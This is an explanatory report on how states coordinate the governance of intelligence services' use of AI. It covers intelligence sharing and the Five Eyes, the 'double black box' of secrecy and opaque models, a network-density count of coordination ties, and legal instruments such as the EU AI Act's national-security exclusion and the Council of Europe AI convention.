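# How States Coordinate the Governance of Intelligence Services' Use of AI and Other Emerging Technologies

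## Intelligence services, AI and what states could coordinate

An intelligence service is a state body that secretly collects and analyses information for national security. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ intercept communications and help protect their own governments' systems. The CIA recruits sources abroad, and China's Ministry of State Security works both abroad and at home. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes ministers and commanders as delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves.

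Intelligence work follows a repeating process called the intelligence cycle. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) combines several agencies' models of the cycle into one. In this version, a decision-maker sets priorities and the service collects data to match. Staff then process the data, work out what it means and send the result to whoever needs it, and the readers' feedback resets the priorities. AI is used mostly for processing and analysis, where there is far more material than staff can read.

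Intelligence governance consists of the laws, approvals, internal rules and reviews that determine what an intelligence service may do, and nearly all of it is national. Many democracies also have an oversight body, an institution outside the service that checks whether the service obeys the law. This may be an inspector-general, as in New Zealand, or a parliamentary committee, as in Britain. The powers of these bodies vary a good deal. *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), by five European intelligence oversight bodies, reports that the Danish board can order the deletion of data about a person who applies to it, while the Norwegian committee cannot.

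### How services deal with foreign partners

No intelligence service can collect everything its government wants to know, so services trade with each other. DCAF's *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable*, a 2015 guide from a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces, describes this trade as a form of barter. A large service may give a smaller one equipment and training in exchange for information or for surveillance carried out on its behalf. Partners also host each other's facilities, supply software and run covert operations together. By one estimate DCAF cites, foreign services supplied as much as 60% of the CIA's intelligence product during the Cold War.

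Intelligence services share material less widely the more they would lose if it leaked. They share broad assessments of another country's foreign policy fairly widely, including with NATO, but usually give details of a suspect's movements to one trusted partner at a time. Only very close partners exchange raw intercepts, and hardly any service passes on raw reports from human sources, since those can reveal the source. The sharing agreements are mostly letters of intent or memorandums without legal force, and governments classify even the existence of some of them. The agreements also depend on politics. The United States once cut off intelligence cooperation with New Zealand to punish it for barring ships that carried nuclear weapons.

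Nearly all of this exchange takes place under the third party rule, also called originator control. A service may not pass on a partner's information, or use it for a new purpose, without that partner's consent. The rule protects sources and helps services trust each other. According to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, part of a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency, it also keeps one piece of intelligence from reaching a service by several routes and looking like independent confirmation of itself. But the rule makes oversight harder. DCAF found that services usually count oversight bodies as third parties, and so are reluctant to show them anything that came from abroad. Oversight bodies also cannot summon the foreign officials who know the rest. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a single report, but much harder to apply to an AI model built from thousands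 of them.

### The Five Eyes

The closest of these partnerships is the Five Eyes, made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. On 5 March 1946, British and American signals-intelligence authorities signed an agreement to share as much as possible with minimal restrictions, and in 1955 they expanded it into what is now the UKUSA Agreement (NSA, 2021). Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The partnership now also includes law enforcement and security agencies. Membership may also limit a state's freedom to act alone. When Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, France suggested that Britain might struggle to continue its own because of the alliance's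 constraints, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the 'Five Eyes' intelligence-sharing alliance?* (2025).

### What services do with AI

The best-documented uses of AI are mundane. Canada's signals-intelligence service built its own translation tool, which it deployed in late 2022 and its analysts can use on more than 100 languages. This example comes from *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, in which New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, Horsley (2024), collected what services and their overseers had disclosed. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, uses machine learning to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls. It also uses AI to detect beheadings and torture in videos, so that staff don't have to watch them, and to help analysts judge whether someone who watches extremist material may turn to terrorism.

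Searching and sorting is the other main use. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a deep-learning system that University of Missouri researchers used to search satellite images of 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. Most of the commentators Blanchard and Taddeo reviewed, however, doubted that AI could predict something as specific as a single terrorist attack.

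Almost all of this rests on what services choose to disclose. One partial exception is an Australian inspector-general's inquiry of May 2024, which found that the six agencies under review used AI mainly to help human analysts and did not let it act or decide on its own. That finding may be out of date. In a May 2026 lecture, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for a national cyber defence that would use AI agents at machine speed. She also said that GCHQ was integrating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, more deeply into its operations.

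Much the same questions arise with commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for breaking into phones, and with location data, which phone apps collect and brokers sell to any buyer. A law that requires a warrant to tap a phone may not cover buying a year of its owner's location data. Quantum codebreaking raises these questions too. Keast-Butler expects working quantum computers to defeat the encryption that protects today's secrets. A service can store encrypted traffic now and read it then, so partners who exchange such traffic are in effect also deciding what each will be able to read later.

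### Three things to coordinate

States could coordinate the rules for intelligence services' use of AI, the exchange of data and models between services, or warnings about AI itself and limits on it. These are separate projects, and allies and rivals want different things from each.

Rules for a service's own use of AI set out who approves a tool, how the service tests it and when a human must review the output. Allies have a practical reason to align these rules. A British analyst who acts on a Canadian assessment relies on whatever checks Canada applied to the model behind it, and a government with strict safeguards may have to withhold data from a partner that lacks them. Still, no ally wants to give a partner a veto over its tools. Rivals have little reason to agree on such rules, because neither could see whether the other followed them, and a service that followed them alone might be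 at a disadvantage. General AI rules leave much of this area uncovered because many of them, including the European Union's AI Act, contain a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts intelligence or defence activity.

Allies mostly want to exchange more data and models, but they argue about who may reuse the data, who may copy the model, and what a small partner gets for the raw material it supplies. Rivals want to protect their own data and models and, where they can, steal the other side's. Rival services do sometimes talk, because secrecy lets them do so when their governments officially do not. DCAF gives the example of the relationship between Israel and Jordan before 1994.

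Warnings and limits concern the technology, regardless of who uses it. A state might warn others that a new model can find security flaws in the software that runs power grids, or promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Rivals have more to gain from this project than from the other two, because some accidents would hurt both sides. For instance, a clash between two states' autonomous cyber tools could escalate into armed conflict without anyone deciding that it should. But a rival's promise is worth little without verification, which means collecting and judging evidence of whether a state is keeping an agreement. Much of that evidence would have to come from intelligence services, which are reluctant to reveal what they can see. Allies worry less about each other's compliance and want early warning from one another, and those without leading AI firms also want access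 to the models.

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council, expects the regulation of national-security AI to follow the path of hostile cyber operations rather than that of nuclear arms control. Close allies may cooperate modestly, but a global agreement is very unlikely without a crisis, and states will make most of the rules at home. Deeks repeated this view in a March 2026 lecture, citing the difficulty of enforcement, as Handrinos (2026) reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. That difficulty is a strong argument against limits but a much weaker one against warnings, because the receiving state can check a warning itself or ignore it, and allies already exchange intelligence without enforceable agreements.

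### What AI changes

Readers of a conventional intelligence report can see which partner supplied it and what restrictions came with it, and the service can withdraw it. Training a model on such reports adjusts millions or billions of numbers in response to all the data together, and afterwards nobody can readily tell which numbers came from one partner's intercepts. Horsley adds that training on bulk data typically means using it for a new purpose, although states are normally supposed to collect personal data for a specific one. A service may also start to collect data to train the model rather than to answer an intelligence question.

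The outputs are also hard to explain. An analyst who judges someone dangerous can list the reasons, whereas a model may give the same person a high score for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Horsley noted that, in August 2024, services had no duty to label AI-generated intelligence. A partner could therefore receive an AI-generated assessment without knowing it, feed it into its own model and send back an apparent confirmation. The third party rule is supposed to prevent this kind of circular confirmation, but it works only if people can tell where a piece of intelligence came from.

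Private firms increasingly own the best AI systems. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the NSA is negotiating with developers for "access to all the models" on the market. *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story, based on anonymous sources, that about six engineers from the AI company Anthropic were working at the NSA in June 2026 to put its restricted cybersecurity model, Mythos, to use in intelligence. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to permit certain uses of its models. A firm's terms can thus affect what a service can do, and two governments that agree to share a model may also need the owner's consent.

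### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks calls the resulting accountability problem the "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, because classification hides national-security decisions from the public and, to a large extent, from legislators and courts. The inner box is the AI system, since even its programmers generally cannot tell how it arrived at a recommendation. An overseer checking whether an operation was lawful must now also check whether the AI tool was lawful. To judge whether a decision was sensible, the overseer must judge a prediction that the decision-maker could not examine either. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on an official who had no influence over the algorithm.

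In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) points out that members of Congress may not know that AI helped produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know that there is anything to investigate. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the training data, especially when a contractor did the training. Deeks proposes that Congress require reports on high-risk uses of AI, much as it does for covert action. Patel welcomes the idea but notes that a covert operation is a discrete event, while an AI system may run continuously in the background, so Congress would first have to decide what counts as something to report.

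Secrecy is probably the worse of the two obstacles. An overseer can measure how often an opaque system errs without understanding how it works, as the Missouri researchers did with their missile sites. But this requires access to the system and a set of cases with known answers. The inspectors-general of the Defense Department and the NSA announced in August 2021 that they would evaluate the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, and they reported in October 2022. The public had still not seen the report, even in declassified form, when the American Civil Liberties Union requested the NSA's records on AI in March 2024 (ACLU, 2024). Governments can be more open. Patel points to the US surveillance court, whose partly redacted opinions have let outsiders judge programmes that were secret for years.

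Working with foreign partners adds to the secrecy around a service's tools. Horsley warned that if a New Zealand service used a tool from a Five Eyes partner, the service might have only a limited understanding of it, and its inspector-general could hardly learn more from the service than the service knew. The five countries' overseers compare notes in their own council. Deeks hopes that allies will act as a check on the United States, because they see some of its tools and it needs their help. But the larger partner often has more leverage. According to DCAF, small and medium-sized states rely heavily on larger partners for information, and the United States cut off intelligence to New Zealand when the two fell out over nuclear ships.

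## Counting how much coordination exists

Deeks expects states to make most of these rules at home, which implies that they coordinate little. Counting can test that, at least roughly. Take a group of n states and let m be the number of pairs that have an arrangement of some stated kind, such as an agreement to exchange intercepts. The group contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so the share of pairs with an arrangement is

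2m / (n(n−1))

This share is the group's coordination density. It is 0 if no state has such an arrangement with any other, and 1 if every state has one with every other. The formula is standard in the study of networks, but it is a working measure of intelligence cooperation, not an established index. There is also no agreed value below which a network counts as thin.

### A worked example

The Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands and China make 21 pairs of states. If the only ties are the 10 among the Five Eyes, the density, or share of pairs with a tie, is 10/21, or 0.48. The 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528 pairs, so the same 10 ties give a density of about 0.0005. Whether coordination is thin therefore depends on which states ought to be coordinating. Only the handful of states that share AI models ought to coordinate on a rule for reusing them, but nearly all states ought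 to coordinate on a warning about a flaw in power-grid software.

Trade and defence agreements offer a comparison. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of how networks of agreements fit together, counts 1,771 bilateral trade-agreement links among 80 economies, a density of 0.56. Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, reports nearly a thousand bilateral defence cooperation agreements in force. The defence network is sparser, with a density of only about 0.05 even if each agreement joined a different pair of UN members. That is still a hundred times the Five Eyes figure, and these agreements can cover the exchange of classified information. But two states can agree to train together and trade arms without agreeing on anything about their intelligence services' use of AI.

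### Stricter ties

The figure also depends on what counts as a tie. Oversight bodies are a good test because they publish more about their dealings with each other than the services do. The Five Eyes oversight bodies belong to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC). Under the *Charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2024), they meet in person at least once a year and by secure link every quarter. The *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* records a London session in which members compared how each country oversees AI.

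The Netherlands and the United Kingdom may be one more pair with regular contact. The Dutch oversight body, CTIVD, says it may keep up regular contact with foreign counterparts and share lessons with them (CTIVD, 2026). Its British counterpart, IPCO, said in *Strengthening oversight* (2018) that it intended to contribute to a European effort in which the Dutch take part. If regular contact followed, 11 of the 21 pairs have it.

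| Tie between oversight bodies | Pairs | Density among the seven states |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contact | 10 or 11 | 0.48 or 0.52 |
| Written commitment to cooperate | 10 | 0.48 |
| Legally binding duty to cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Joint investigation | 0 known | 0 |

Coordination is about as dense at the level of written commitment as at the level of contact, but there is none beyond that. The council's original charter commits members to facilitating information sharing, but only within their own laws, and its last line is "This charter is not legally binding." Any member can leave by giving notice. The council has since adopted a revised charter, and the amendments it has described concern its structure and a rotating secretariat.

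Two bodies could investigate together without a binding duty, so the last row could in principle be higher than the one above it. But the original charter only lets members explore where cooperation on reviews is permitted, and the Dutch body has no legal basis for joint investigations. The closest thing to a joint investigation took place in Europe. CTIVD's *Joint Statement* (2018) describes how the overseers of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated their own services' exchange of data on foreign terrorist fighters. They met regularly for three years to compare methods and shared no classified data. Adding these five countries to the Five Eyes gives a group of ten in which 20 of 45 pairs are in regular contact, a density of 0.44, while the density for joint investigations is still zero.

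### Groupings centred on China and Russia

A count of Western arrangements alone would miss some of the most relevant ones. The anti-terrorism centre of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, reports that the security chiefs of eight members approved recommendations on 26 May 2026 on how security agencies and special services should use AI (CIS ATC, 2026). The eight members were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. They form 28 pairs of states, compared with 10 for the Five Eyes.

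The document's recommendations are less clear. In an account carried by Trend, Azerbaijan's State Security Service expected the document to improve the agencies' operational capabilities, which sounds more like help with adopting AI than limits on its use. Russia may also want to steer its partners away from Western products. TASS's *FSB chief suggests considering reasons for West's interest in digital innovations* reports that the head of Russia's domestic security service told the same meeting that nobody can guarantee the transparency of foreign AI models used in government decisions.

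CIS foreign-intelligence chiefs meet separately. Delegations from nine states attended their October 2025 session, where the chiefs signed a memorandum on the need to expand cooperation, according to Kabar's *Chiefs of CIS intelligence agencies identify extremism, interference with integration as threats* (2025). In a speech there, Sergey Naryshkin, director of Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR), called the struggle for advantage in AI a new conflict zone, according to TASS's *Struggle for AI dominance becomes new conflict zone*. The chiefs met again in September 2026, but the SVR statement quoted in RIA Novosti's *СВР* (2026) mentions only "current areas of further cooperation" and geopolitical instability.

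China's main grouping of this kind is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), whose ten members also include Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. Meher's *Security Mechanisms of Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO)* describes the SCO's Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure, based in Tashkent, as a permanent body for coordinating the members' special services. Dawn lists intelligence sharing, databases of banned groups and joint drills among the body's tasks.

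SCO RATS's *Information note about the 44th meeting of the Council* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the council of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure took measures to help members cooperate in using AI against "terrorism, separatism, and extremism", but it gives no details of tools, data or safeguards. At its next meeting, the council planned exercises in China on detecting extremist use of the internet and a joint information operation in India, but UzA's *Tashkent hosts the 45th meeting of the SCO RATS Council* lists no AI project. The structure is likely to grow, since the SCO's leaders have decided to build a broader centre for security threats on top of it (SCO RATS, *On Participation in the International Counter-Terrorism Seminar*, 2026). At their 2026 summit in Bishkek, member states also signed a general memorandum on AI cooperation, according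 to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026).

Six states belong to both the CIS eight and the SCO ten, so adding the groups' 28 and 45 pairs would count 15 pairs twice. Together the groups have twelve members and 66 possible pairs, of which 58 have a tie, a density of 0.88. By this measure, the states around China and Russia are far more closely coordinated than the seven in the first example, but the 58 pairs include India and Pakistan, and Armenia and Azerbaijan, which are unlikely to share much with each other.

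### The existing arrangements

Several broader arrangements also touch on intelligence work. In December 2022, 38 countries and the European Union adopted a declaration, published by the OECD, on government access to personal data held by companies. It links 703 pairs of states, seventy times as many as the Five Eyes. Because the Netherlands signed it, counting it as a tie would raise the density among the seven states from 0.48 to 0.71. The Brussels Memorandum of December 2025, which the UN describes as a set of non-binding good practices, covers oversight of counter-terrorism. *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (Deccan Chronicle) reports that Five Eyes security ministers discussed AI in Sydney in 2026. *Pakistan set to assume SCO chair* (The News, 2026) reports that China hosted the signing ceremony for a new World AI Cooperation Organisation that same year,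 with Pakistan among the founders.

| Arrangement | Members | Subject | Legal force | Reaches intelligence services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKUSA Agreement | Five Eyes | Signals intelligence | Agreement between agencies | Yes |
| FIORC | Five Eyes oversight bodies | Comparing methods of review, including for AI | Non-binding original charter | Yes, through overseers |
| Sydney talks, 2026 | Five Eyes security ministers | AI, terrorism and organised crime | None; talks only | Indirectly |
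| European overseers' group | Belgium, Denmark, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | Oversight of data exchange | Joint statement | Yes, through overseers |
| CIS security chiefs' AI document | Eight CIS states | Agencies' use of AI | Recommendations | Yes |
| CIS intelligence chiefs' conference | Nine states at the 2025 session | Foreign intelligence | Memorandum | Yes |
| SCO anti-terrorist structure | Ten SCO states | Counter-terrorism, including use of AI | Permanent body; status of AI measures unclear | Yes |
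| SCO AI memorandum, 2026 | SCO states | AI cooperation | Memorandum | No known provision |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Pakistan and other founders | AI cooperation | Founding agreement | No known provision |
| OECD declaration, 2022 | 38 countries and the EU | Government access to company-held data | Non-binding | Yes |
| Brussels Memorandum, 2025 | Global Counterterrorism Forum | Counter-terrorism oversight | Non-binding | In part |
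| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | AI and human rights | Binding treaty | Parties may leave out national security |
| Defence cooperation agreements | Nearly 1,000 pairs at most | Defence, including classified information | Formal agreements | Possibly |

No arrangement in the table is known to impose a binding duty and cover both AI and intelligence services. The same states also recur from row to row, so a new arrangement among them may add hardly any new pairs of states. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar pattern in civilian AI governance, where only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

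### What a count leaves out

Secrecy is the main difficulty in counting how much coordination exists. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the published rules of places that host no developer of frontier models, from Brazil and Kenya to the European Union. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a full search of official sources and a check by an outside expert, and marked the coverage as uncertain if they could not complete the search. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

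Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security. States often govern these through unpublished instruments, and a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether a secret one exists. They concluded that any count would be systematically incomplete.

A count of ties between intelligence services has the same problem, so it is best given as a range. In the seven-state example, ten pairs have a known tie and the other eleven are uncertain. Five of the eleven link the Netherlands to a Five Eyes country. Some of these pairs probably have arrangements, since CTIVD describes the Dutch services' foreign partnerships as increasingly close-knit. If all five do, the density is 0.71. Strictly, the public record is compatible with any density from 0.48 to 1, though a density of 1 would require China to have an arrangement with all six other states.

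Even a publicly known contact may reveal very little about what states have agreed. Meduza's *Head of Russian intelligence service on meeting with CIA director* (2026) reports that the CIA's director visited Moscow in August 2026 and met Naryshkin, who would say only that they had discussed matters within the purview of intelligence services. The meeting counts as a contact between the United States and Russia, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two countries made any commitments.

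Density also doesn't measure how strong a tie is. CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026) argues that dependence on a volatile United States has made the partnership brittle, and points out that Canada was threatened with removal in 2025 in a dispute over tariffs. Removal would cut the ten ties to six and the density among the seven states from 0.48 to 0.29, but a loss of trust without removal would change neither number.

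### Whether more ties would mean better governance

Ties may reinforce one another. Kinne argues in *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, a later study of defence cooperation agreements, that how much cooperation an agreement produces depends on the other agreements around it. But adding bilateral agreements can still leave gaps. *Links Are Not Enough* identifies 23,891 groups of three economies in the trade network in which every pair has a link, and about a quarter of these groups have no treaty common to all three. Intelligence services could easily have the same problem. Suppose one service lets a second train a model on its data but forbids a third to see that data, and the second then gives the third its model. Each bilateral agreement may be clear, but the three services still have no common rule for the model. In the trade case, 76 well-chosen three-way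 agreements would be enough to expose every inconsistency, so who signs the next agreement may matter more than how many agreements there are.

The harder objection is that states can coordinate on bad practices. *The Role of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in Shaping the Security of Central Asian States* summarises Ambrosio's argument that SCO cooperation helps governments justify action against their opponents as a fight against extremism. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Through the Themes of AI, Biothreats, and Cyber Operations* (2026) makes a similar charge about the CIS meeting that approved the AI document, warning that members could import Russian repression and a definition of extremism that includes political and media activity. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a strong motive to make this charge, but there is reason to worry even without relying on its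 account. If two services pool data and AI tools to find "extremists", and one of them counts journalists as extremists, closer cooperation makes things worse.

This problem is not limited to authoritarian states. Privacy International's *Unregulated intelligence sharing poses substantive risks to human rights* raises the same concern about intelligence sharing in general. According to interface's *European Intelligence Oversight Network (EION)*, European services share many institutions and databases, while oversight remains almost entirely domestic. It therefore makes sense to calculate density separately for the services and for their overseers. If density rises among the services but stays the same among the overseers, more intelligence is crossing borders, but overseers on both sides can review no more of it than before.

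## Choosing between a treaty, a declaration and an informal arrangement

Most of the arrangements that apply to intelligence services are non-binding, partly because of the legal form states choose. States that want to coordinate can conclude a treaty, endorse a declaration or let their agencies agree on terms in a memorandum.

A treaty binds a state under international law once the state ratifies it, which often requires a vote in parliament. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty only has to avoid defeating its purpose. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties so that the UN can publish them. A declaration is a public promise without legal force, so a government can endorse it in a day and a later government can drop it. An informal arrangement between agencies needs no parliamentary vote and can stay secret.

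| | Treaty | Declaration | Informal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it commits | The state, including later governments | The endorsing government, politically | Usually the agencies |
| Time it takes | Years | Months to draft, a day to endorse | As long as the agencies need |
| What it reveals | Text, members and reservations, sometimes regular reports | Text and endorsers | Possibly nothing, not even its existence |
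| What follows a breach | Legal responsibility, but often no court to rule on it | Criticism | The partner may share less, or nothing |

A binding commitment may not be enforceable. The AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, provides only for negotiation and other peaceful means if two parties disagree about what it requires. A service that breaks an informal sharing arrangement may face consequences sooner, because its partner can stop sharing. However, this sanction mostly helps the stronger partner, and it does not help people whose data the two services exchanged unlawfully.

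### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act would be the most powerful of these instruments if it covered intelligence work, because it applies directly to firms and public bodies throughout the EU. But Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whoever does the work, so it also covers a contractor that sorts intercepts for a service. It extends to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes, so the Act does not apply if an American service runs a model at home and sends the resulting assessments to a Dutch one.

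The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a firm that sells the same system to an intelligence service and a police force must make it comply with the Act. The service may still use it for national security without following the Act's rules. If the police use a service's own system for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

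In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both civilian and national security customers to build two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The recital seems to demand less, since a service can also buy the compliant version. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that systems built only for national security would be profitable. If so, services that buy commercial AI will often get products that meet the Act's standards anyway. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* similarly argues that civilian rules affect security users despite exclusions, because both groups buy the same technology and the rules shape what is on the market. But this effect does not extend to whom a service targets with the product.

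The exclusion does not remove other legal duties. EU data-protection law has its own exception for national security, but Vogiatzoglou explains that EU court rulings confine it to activities that involve no private firms. If a service analyses personal data that an internet provider collected, data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no national-security exclusion. However, member states share no common definition of national security, so a government might avoid the Act by classifying border control, for example, as national security.

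The EU could have narrowed the exclusion in Article 2(3) when it amended the law in July 2026, but it left the paragraph unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2, added a new one and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention's exclusion is wider than the EU's. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is broader than the EU's "exclusively for", so a system that mainly serves the police might be excluded whenever an intelligence service uses it.

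The phrase "not be required" also leaves each party free to apply the convention to its intelligence services. The European Commission (2025) obscured this option by describing national security activities as simply excluded. A few allies could agree to apply the convention to their own services without amending it. Article 3, however, puts national defence outside the convention, and a government could use that clause to exclude a service such as the NSA, which belongs to the US Defense Department.

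A state that relies on the national-security exclusion must still respect international law, including its human-rights obligations, and its own "democratic institutions and processes". Most of this adds little, since the state already had those obligations. Parties to the convention must also set up independent oversight of their compliance and report to each other within two years of joining, but neither duty covers activities that a party has excluded. A state could therefore comply fully without telling the others what AI its intelligence services use.

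The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not Australia or New Zealand. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

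The Council of Europe kept the text of its AI convention loose so that states would join. The looser text attracted signatures from several powerful states, but ratification has been slow. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty to May 2019, when the organisation's governments decided to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. In December 2020, a preparatory committee proposed a framework convention as one option. Such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to apply them. The committee reasoned that detailed rules might be premature, that rigid ones might hold back innovation, and that states would commit more readily to a framework. Governments then settled contentious points in confidential drafting sessions, and Stoyanova finds that the negotiations lowered the level of protection.

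Stoyanova nevertheless argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because the convention's principles can guide how human-rights law develops. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets its own. If it drew on this convention, the principles on transparency and oversight of AI could eventually affect intelligence services despite the exclusion.

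### Exceptions with conditions: Convention 108+

The Council of Europe took a different approach in its 1981 data-protection treaty, Convention 108, which a 2018 protocol will update to Convention 108+ once it enters into force. Wetzling and Dietrich (2021), in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, describe Convention 108+ as the only legally binding data-protection agreement that extends to national security and defence. Article 11 lets a party exempt its intelligence services only from certain provisions and only on certain conditions.

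The treaty allows an exception only if it is "provided for by law", respects the essence of fundamental rights and is "necessary and proportionate" in a democratic society. The provisions open to exceptions include the rule against using personal data for new purposes. A party that wanted to let its services train AI models on bulk intercepts would therefore have to justify it in law, and a secret internal policy would probably not be enough.

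Under Convention 108+, a party may also restrict the powers of its ordinary data-protection authority for national security, but some body must still provide "independent and effective review and supervision" of the services' work. CTIVD (2021), the Dutch oversight body, reads this to mean that no exception may weaken the independence or effectiveness of oversight. The AI convention has no comparable duty for activities that a party excludes on national-security grounds. However, Convention 108+ protects personal data and does not regulate AI as such, so a model that searches satellite images for missile sites would mostly fall outside it.

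Wetzling and Dietrich warn that Convention 108+ will achieve much less if parties use its exceptions to weaken its rules. Moldova's ratification in May 2026 was the 34th of the 38 required for the treaty to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The United States is not a party even to the original version.

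Ratification has been slow partly because it often meant amending laws in several other areas, according to a Council of Europe committee document on Article 11. To some extent, then, the delay reflects the treaty's substantive requirements. A state that has to change its surveillance law before joining has already fulfilled part of the treaty's purpose by the time it joins.

### Declarations and UN resolutions

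Non-binding agreements are faster to reach, but most of them concern armed forces. Their main forum is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compares support for the three summit documents. The table uses RSIS's figures for the first two summits and a later count for the third.

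| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories by July, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the other two Five Eyes members, New Zealand and the United States. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some states were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, although the document was not binding.

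The A Coruña document contains 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, testing and staff training. The one most relevant to intelligence work encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Each state decides for itself what that allows, so the principle commits states to little. RSIS notes that the document omits the permanent dialogue mechanism an expert commission had recommended. This omission is serious because, without regular meetings, nobody has an occasion to ask what the endorsing states have done.

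The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The State Department counted systems that collect and combine intelligence data among the military uses of AI, so the declaration covers some military intelligence work. It does not cover the ordinary work of civilian services such as the CIA or MI5. The OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to company-held data is closer to that work than any of the military texts, though it concerns data rather than AI.

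The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Another 2025 resolution addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. None of these resolutions is binding or deals specifically with intelligence services.

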